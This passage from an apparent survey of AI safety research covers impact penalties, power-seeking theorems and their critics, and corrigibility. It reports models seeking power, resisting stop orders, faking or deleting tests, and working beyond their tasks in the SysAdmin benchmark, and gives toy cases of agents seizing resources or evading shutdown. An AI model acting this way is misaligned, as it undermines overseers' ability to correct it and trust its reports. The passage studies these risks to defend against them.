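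Suppose instead there is no factory, and the agent can run a two-step errand that gives a reward of 1 on the second step. The difference is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.99 − 0.99 · 0.99 = 0.0099, so the penalty for the first step is again about 1.01λ. The errand is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.98. No single λ both allows the errand and prevents the seizure.

The two penalties are the same because the formula compares taking an action with idling for one step and then pursuing R as well as possible. By this measure, an agent that can seize a factory at any time is already nearly as powerful as one that has seized it. The penalty therefore depends on how many steps the agent spends on its best plan, and hardly at all on how much power that plan yields. If idling only delays a takeover, one that needs 1,000 steps would incur about 1,000 times the penalty of one that needs a single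 step.

One critic predicted that the agent would either do nothing or maximize R, depending on λ, and in this example it does. Turner's procedure of slowly lowering λ relies on catastrophic plans incurring a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, but here the penalties are equal.

### What a measure of power misses

POWER and AUP measure what the agent can do, while the conjecture is about what people can do. An agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines a group ordering pizza, all of whom are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves the exact conditions for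 future work. Turner and colleagues also write that they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others.

An agent can also gain control over people while its measured ability hardly changes. Turner noted that confining a superintelligent AI to a box would barely reduce what it could achieve if it tried, since it could probably get out. Getting out would add little to its measured ability, even though it could matter enormously to people.

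Another problem is that power has no single scale. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. The first lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The second lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If there are ten outcomes, an agent that is happy with nine of them and hates the tenth is certain to get what it wants under the first kind of control and has an 11/12 chance under the second. An agent that wants only one of them has a 1/9 chance under the first and a 1/4 chance under the second.

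A designer who measures power with random goals must therefore decide what kinds of goals to sample. If most of them are easy to satisfy, an agent with a demanding goal could exchange the first kind of control for the second and more than double its chance of success while its measured power fell, so a penalty on gains alone would be zero. Turner's later version has the advantage of avoiding this mismatch, because it uses the agent's own goal as the measure.

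However, that version no longer protects against ordinary side effects. If R has no term for vases, breaking one doesn't change how much R the agent can get, so the agent isn't penalized for it at any λ. AUP with random auxiliary goals does protect the vase, because some of those goals depend on it. One commenter worried that AUP would allow an agent to kill someone, since this needn't increase its power. Turner asked why an agent would want to, given that killing usually helps an agent only by gaining it power. This is a reasonable answer about deliberate harm, but it doesn't cover an agent that kills people by releasing poison instead of oxygen because its objective scores both the same.

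### Power-seeking without maximization

An agent can fully maximize its objective and still avoid power. For example, the AUP agent that let itself be switched off in the gridworld was following the best available plan for its penalized reward.

Agents can also seek power without maximizing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the earlier theorems to such agents. A way of choosing is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings (such as the outcomes' utilities) make it favor the first set, rearranging them can make it favor the second. If there are always n different rearrangements that do this, at least n times as many settings favor the second set as the first.

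In the Pac-Man example, a maximizer survives under four of the six ways to assign the utilities, and so does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. Three other agents also survive two thirds of the time on average: a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes, and an agent that ignores the utilities and picks at random. The rate is the same because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive, and none of these agents is biased toward the third.

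Picking an outcome at random is different from acting at random, just as driving to a random address is different from turning the steering wheel at random. The paper illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. An agent that chose at random what to have on its screen after 1,000 steps, and then made it happen, would nearly always leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the room, so no change to its reward would make it do so. A better algorithm such as Go-Explore probably could. The paper speculates that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

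An agent that always heads for the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. Some quantilizers aren't either. If the reference distribution gives the ghost a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks each fruit at most 10% of the time, so it dies at least 80% of the time under any utilities. A designer would want this behavior if death were replaced with "finish the job and stop" and the fruits with two ways to take over a company. The milder choice rule reduces power-seeking here because the reference distribution contains little of it. The satisficer has no reference distribution, and its mildness doesn't reduce power-seeking.

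### How much the theorems establish

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized these arguments, first in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then at greater length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The later paper separates three claims that others often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The third is the one that matters for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

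In Thorstad's view, the theorems show only that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, the strongest claim, that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, but those goals could include helping people or saving the whales.

One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and the agent can't leave the network once it enters. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states, there are three states outside it, and the agent can stay in any of the 100. If rewards are assigned at random, the best state is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so the theorem predicts that most agents will go there and stay. If that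 prediction is right, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. But counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do if a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as just another way of being shut down.

Thorstad also doubts that the count has any bearing on actual agents. Most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, just as most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make that person a criminal. But this doesn't mean the person came close to being one. Whether an agent avoids shutdown depends on how training produces its values. Turner and colleagues had partly acknowledged this, noting that designers try to write good reward functions and that some arrangements are likelier than others.

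These objections are strong against using the theorems to estimate how likely a disaster is, but weaker against the case for a penalty. An agent rewarded only for fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, regardless of how many other reward functions would also give it one. A penalty on power is useful whenever the reward function the designer wrote makes power useful. Such a reward function leaves out the competing values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and the penalty is a crude substitute for them.

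Thorstad also replies that designers no longer have to write goals as bare formulas, because language models understand moral reasons. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. Its answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with real opportunities. Turner makes the standard counterargument that a capable AI may know what people want and still act on a different objective.

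Tarsney takes a position between the two. Some kinds of power are useful for nearly all goals, and the theory predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any maximizer would give up a lot to obtain. It predicts little about an agent among many rivals of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

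### Power-seeking in current models

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested how often language models seek power in ordinary work. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". Each model acted as the administrator of an isolated Linux computer. For instance, a model asked to set up secure remote login would be seeking power if it also added its own key so that it could get back in later.

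AUP penalizes an agent for any gain in ability compared with doing nothing, even one that the task requires. Azarm and colleagues count only gains beyond what the task requires, so somebody has to judge what it requires. They used another language model for this, which looked for five kinds of behavior: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment without permission, and concealment.

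Seven models from 2025 and early 2026 completed 2,800 tasks in total. The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's behavior looked more like confusion than strategy. It read the names of later tasks in its queue, inferred what they involved and started on them without being asked. To test the judge, the researchers also explicitly told a model to expand its privileges and ignore orders to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

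Half of the tasks included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If models had a strong drive to survive, this threat should have increased power-seeking. When the threat was the only added pressure, 7 of 700 tasks were flagged, compared with 14 of 700 with no added pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier tasks, and it openly gave its pass rate as the reason.

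The low rates fit Thorstad's doubt that models pursue power by default. They do not test the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which concerns optimal policies, because these models had at most 25 turns per task and little to gain from controlling the machine. Rates were higher on longer tasks, at 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. The figures may also be unreliable because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the models being tested, and people reviewed only a sample of the tasks it had cleared.

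The count also depends on what the researchers classified as power-seeking. Partway through, models received a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to changing goals, although an AI that won't stop when told to is a standard worry about power-seeking. Opus had some reason for suspicion, since the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, which a cautious administrator might well distrust.

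Some models also cheated more often than they sought power. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.089 for gaming its tests and 0.008 for power-seeking. When it couldn't compile a database program, it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. GPT-5.2 struggled with a server for 15 turns and then deleted the test script. Neither model needed more power to cheat, so a penalty on gains in power would not have given either one a reason to stop.

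## Wrong objectives as the target of the penalty

The models that faked or deleted their tests in *SysAdmin* satisfied a score that didn't express what the researchers wanted. Taylor and colleagues divide research on such mistakes into *value specification*, which tries to make the intended goal easier to write down, and *error tolerance*, which tries to build systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the goal is somewhat wrong. An impact penalty can serve as error tolerance because it limits what the agent destroys while pursuing the objective, even though it leaves the mistake in that objective.

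### A game of corrections

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers write a reward function, the agent follows the best policy for it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong. The agent should keep its *regret* low over the whole game. Regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have earned under the correct reward function and the amount it did earn.

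Their example is a robotic assistant in a factory. A mistake in its reward might send it to the wrong place, which wastes a little time, or lead it to break an expensive machine. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the robot could earn 1 per round under the correct reward, and it earns nothing for the 10 rounds that the designers need to find the mistake. If the machine is intact, the regret is 10. If the robot broke the machine and can earn only 0.2 in each of the remaining 90 rounds, the regret is 10 + 90 · 0.8 = 82, of which 72 comes after the designers have fixed the reward.

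The designers can't tell the robot to protect its ability to earn the correct reward, because they haven't managed to write that reward down. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the robot's ability to pursue other goals. A broken machine or spilled paint gets in the way of so many goals that the correct one is probably among them. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues got much of this protection from a single auxiliary goal.

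*Conservative Agency* suggests loosely interpreting λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be. Designers who are sure of the reward can set λ to 0, since a penalty would only make the agent worse at the right task. Designers with doubts give up some task reward for protection in case it is wrong. Designers also express a belief when they choose a baseline. If they choose the starting state, they assume that the world was already well arranged for the correct goal. If they choose the inaction baseline, they assume that events already under way will arrange it that way. If they choose the stepwise baseline, they assume that people and other processes keep rearranging it for that goal in response to the agent.

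AUP penalizes reversible changes only lightly, so it offers little protection against harm that the agent could easily undo. A robot that parks a crate in front of the fire exit every morning will keep doing so until somebody notices and corrects the reward.

### Deriving a penalty from uncertainty

Turner and colleagues' delayed specification game is a version of this game with an exact solution, and the earlier defense of regularization took its formula from it. At each step, with probability p, a person tells the agent the true reward function. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who doesn't know the next destination but can wait where customers are likely to appear.

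They prove that until the person reveals the function, the agent does best by maximizing

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the average reward in state s over the possible reward functions, and E[V(s)] is the average return the agent could get from s if it learned the true function there. The first term covers the case in which the agent has to go on guessing, and the second the case in which it finds out now.

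A constant p makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which avoids the extreme difficulty that hidden information can cause. The chance of a correction is the same at every step, so the agent need not keep track of time. If the designers know only how many steps a correction takes on average, Turner and colleagues recommend setting p to 1 divided by that number.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that two objectives, A and B, are equally likely. The agent is in a state where it receives a reward of 0.5 per step under either objective. It can wait there or move to one of two final states, which it can never leave. One gives a reward of 1 per step under A and 0.2 under B, and the other gives the reverse. Either final state gives 0.6 per step on average, so an agent that will never learn the objective should move to one immediately. Its expected return is then 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, compared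 with 5 for waiting forever.

If the agent learns the objective while it is waiting, it collects 0.5 for the current step and then 1 per step in the right final state, which comes to 0.5 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.5. If it learns the objective in a final state, the information is useless, and its return is still 6 on average. So

R′(waiting) = (1 − p) · 0.5 + p · 9.5 = 0.5 + 9p

R′(final state) = (1 − p) · 0.6 + p · 6 = 0.6 + 5.4p

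Waiting is better if 3.6p is more than 0.1, so p must exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. The agent should therefore wait if the average delay is less than 36 steps. With p = 0.1, waiting for the answer has an expected return of 1.4/0.19, or about 7.4, compared with 6 for a final state.

The penalty form of the solution gives the same threshold, p = 1/36. In this form, the agent maximizes average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the attainable value it has lost compared with the baseline. At the threshold, p/(1 − p) is 1/35. With waiting as the baseline, moving to a final state loses 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 of attainable value, so the penalty is 3.5/35 = 0.1 per step, which equals the extra reward from the final state.

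The agent waits because 7.4 is more than 6, so its caution comes from ordinary maximization of expected utility.

The derivation also gives λ a different meaning from its meaning in *Conservative Agency*. The weight p/(1 − p) depends on how soon a correction will come, not on how wrong the reward is. When p = 0, the weight is zero even if the agent has no idea which objective is right, because it will never get to use the options it preserves. Doubt about the objective enters separately, through the probabilities of A and B. Designers who set λ according to how much they distrust the reward should also consider whether anyone will notice a mistake and fix it.

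AUP doesn't follow from this game, partly because it uses the reward that the designers wrote, while the game uses the average R̄. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game. They describe the choice of baseline and deviation measure as "more of an art than a science".

### Grading AUP on hidden goals

Turner and colleagues used the game to grade AUP. In two of the 2019 gridworlds, the one with the crate and the one with the pacing person, they compared an AUP agent with an agent that followed the best policy for the task reward alone. Each agent acted for ten steps and then received a reward function it had never seen. Its score was what it had earned under that function in the first ten steps plus the most it could earn afterwards. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.01.

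On 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher 78% of the time in the crate world, with an average lead of 15.6. In the world with the person it scored higher only 49% of the time. It still led by 1.2 on average, because its wins were typically larger than its losses. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ.

They then used the designers' intended objective, which gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. The AUP agent led by 472 in the crate world and by 495 in the other. When they reversed every sign in this objective, so that it rewarded the side effect, the AUP agent trailed by only 2 in the crate world and 20 in the other.

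The scores are lopsided because pushing the crate into the corner is irreversible. At a discount factor of 0.996, losing 2 at every step forever totals 2/0.004 = 500, and the ordinary agent can't avoid most of that loss once the crate is stuck. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner after step ten if the new objective rewards that, so it loses only a few steps of reward. Keeping the crate movable is therefore useful even if the designers may have got the sign wrong. The large leads are weak evidence for AUP in general, since its designers built it to pass these two tests, as Turner and colleagues point out.

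### Preparing for an unknown second task

Krakovna reached a similar method from a different starting point. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment. If nobody were going to use a room again, it wouldn't matter whether the agent broke a vase in it. On this account, the agent's current task can be correct, but the agent doesn't know the next one.

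The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues adds a bonus to the task reward at each step:

λ · (1 − γ) · (average attainable return on a future task)

The future task is to reach a randomly chosen state, and the factor 1 − γ represents the chance that the current task ends at this step and the next one begins. Turner and colleagues describe this method as approximately a special case of their game, one where each possible objective rewards a single state. The older idea of rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is also a special case, with only one future task.

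As described earlier, the full method pays the agent only for tasks that it could also have done had it been inactive. A two-state example in the paper shows why this filter is necessary. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich, which can't be undone, and the agent can take the sandwich away. Let F₀ be the probability that the future task requires the sandwich and F₁ the probability that it requires the empty plate. Without the filter, the agent gains by taking the sandwich whenever

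F₀ > (1 − γ) · F₁

With γ = 0.9, the agent lets the person eat only if the empty plate is at least ten times as likely to be useful as the sandwich. If the agent protects the sandwich, it can still get an empty plate one step later, so it loses little by interfering.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on new versions of the sushi, vase and box worlds and on two puzzles based on the game Sokoban, in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so it can't do the task reversibly, but it can choose whether to shove the boxes into places from which nobody can retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, which means interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others:

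| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A small neural network that estimates the attainable value of any goal state could handle the puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

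Krakovna and colleagues chose λ in a way that real designers could copy, unlike in the earlier experiments on relative reachability. They used the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it with the network.

The penalty can also misrepresent what people want. Treating every future state as equally likely to be someone's goal is a simplification, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback. In the interview, Krakovna doubted that any useful impact measure could ignore human values, and cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may matter a great deal if it isn't. If designers have to tell the agent which options matter, they can get that wrong too.

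### An agent that values its own power

The attainable value in the delayed specification game, apart from the reward for the current step, is POWER, Turner's formal measure of power. An agent that doesn't yet know its objective therefore has a reason to gain power.

Suppose the waiting agent in the earlier example gets a single chance to take over a workshop. Taking it would leave the agent's reward at 0.5 per step while it waits, but would raise the reward it could earn after learning the objective from 1 to 1.5 per step. Its attainable return would rise from 9.5 to 0.5 + 0.9 · 15 = 14. With p = 0.1, its expected return would rise from 7.4 to 9.7, so it takes the workshop. If neither A nor B has a term for the workshop's owner, the owner's consent does not affect the agent's decision.

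AUP counts the same gain as impact. With A and B as the auxiliary goals, taking the workshop increases the agent's attainable value for each by 0.9 · 4.5 = 4.05 compared with doing nothing, so the unscaled version subtracts 4.05λ. AUP penalizes such gains so that the designers can still correct the agent. This safeguard is unnecessary in the delayed specification game, which assumes that correction will happen. The person's only move is to announce the true reward function, and the agent can't prevent that.

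The agent would not want to prevent it anyway, since learning the objective raises its expected return from 7.4 to 9.5. But if people could also switch the agent off, its return would fall to 0, and it would have a reason to stop them. Turner and colleagues also mention the danger that the agent may go so far away that people can no longer easily reach and correct it. Krakovna added a warning to the interview that an agent with an incentive to interfere with events that remove options may try to take control of its environment to keep it stable, which would threaten human autonomy.

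The two aims in *Conservative Agency* can conflict. More power makes it easier for the agent to achieve the correct objective later, but can make it harder for people to give the agent that objective.

### When an incomplete objective is costly

The case for insurance also depends on how much damage a wrong objective can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. A robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

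Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers' objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. In the simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below where it started.

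Suppose the site starts with values of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and that no value can go below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Robot maximizes revenue plus engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Same, with diversity and well-being held fixed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

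Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. They also give two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers leave out. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any large enough change to the world must either be impossible or leave people worse off. The second condition can hold if each further gain in an attribute matters less to people or requires giving up more of something else.

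A robot that holds every attribute missing from its objective at its starting value cannot do this damage. Any gain in its objective is a real gain, as long as the objective is right about the attributes it includes. In the table, utility rises from 16 to 19.5. It can't reach 20, because that would require the robot to give up some diversity and well-being.

Regular corrections can close this gap. Suppose the designers next tell the robot to maximize revenue plus diversity while holding engagement and well-being fixed. The squares of revenue and diversity add up to 14 + 36 = 50, so revenue plus diversity is highest when both are 5. Doing the same with engagement and well-being brings all four attributes to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best outcome if each new objective consists of the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility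 for the resources they use.

Corrections without a restriction on impact do worse, because the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone can react. To guard against the worst case, the designers would have to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

These results support using low impact and correction together, as in the iterated game. But the robot in the model holds the missing attributes exactly constant, while a real penalty only discourages the changes that its measure detects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

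### Confident mistakes

An agent that is cautious because it is uncertain may stop being cautious once it becomes confident. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* uses a sealed envelope to illustrate the appeal of uncertainty. A designer tells an AI to maximize whatever utility function is in the envelope, without letting it look inside. The AI guesses that the function is about paperclips, but when the designer says it's about staples, it switches to staples.

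Taylor and colleagues accept that such uncertainty could counteract dangerous incentives, but they argue that those incentives would "re-appear immediately" if the system were ever confidently wrong. For example, a system convinced that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure might gather as many resources as it could to put people on opiates.

The waiting example shows how confidence removes caution. Let c be the probability that the agent gives to objective A. If it moves to the final state that suits A, its expected return is

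10 · (c + 0.2 · (1 − c)) = 2 + 8c

With p = 0.1, waiting is worth 7.4, so the agent stops waiting once c exceeds about 0.67. If c is above about 0.94, it moves even when waiting one step would reveal the objective, because 2 + 8c then exceeds 9.5. If B turns out to be right, the correction comes too late and the agent earns 0.2 per step forever.

This would be a good bet for an agent whose 94% confidence was justified. So the objection applies to agents with wrong beliefs about the objective. More evidence won't necessarily correct those beliefs, because an agent that starts by giving the true objective a probability of zero will never come to believe in it.

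*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an uncertain agent can still make such a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximize a person's reward function while learning what it is. In Carey's game, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot doesn't know which. A risky path gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe path gives a reward of 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the risky path's reward as 2 + 52θ.

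The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky path. Both are more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person tells it about θ. In 5% of games the error coincides with θ = 1, and the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, and the person can't gain more than 2 in any game, so the person is better off not using the robot. An off-switch on the risky path makes no difference, because the faulty robot still expects more reward from ignoring a shutdown order.

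Carey also considers a robot that the programmers have hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The person can then order it to take the safe path and shut it down if it doesn't, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty robot goes around the place where the order would take effect if it can. Carey concludes that a robot relying on uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter.

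A penalty with a fixed λ doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose the risky path has a measured impact of 1 and the safe path has none. If λ is above 53, then 54 − λ is less than 1, so even the faulty robot takes the safe path and the person gets 1 every time. But the designers would have to choose a λ large enough to offset an error they don't know about. The penalty would also rule out earning 2 when θ is 0. No λ would help if the impact measure missed the harm. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues cite Carey's result and say that an advantage of AUP is that it encourages an agent to accept shutdown without needing a correct model of the possible human reward functions.

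Nayebi rejects uncertainty as the main safeguard for a more general reason, a proof that no single reward function can make a maximizing agent meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. Each of these environments has an off-switch and an action that replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice any ordinary reward. Nayebi instead proposes the ranked design described earlier, whose safety terms outrank the task even when the assistant is sure what the task is.

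Penalties could also make developers overconfident. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna worried that an impact measure might seem to work and lead developers to leave out other safeguards. A very capable system might then game the measure or cause harm in a case the measure didn't cover.
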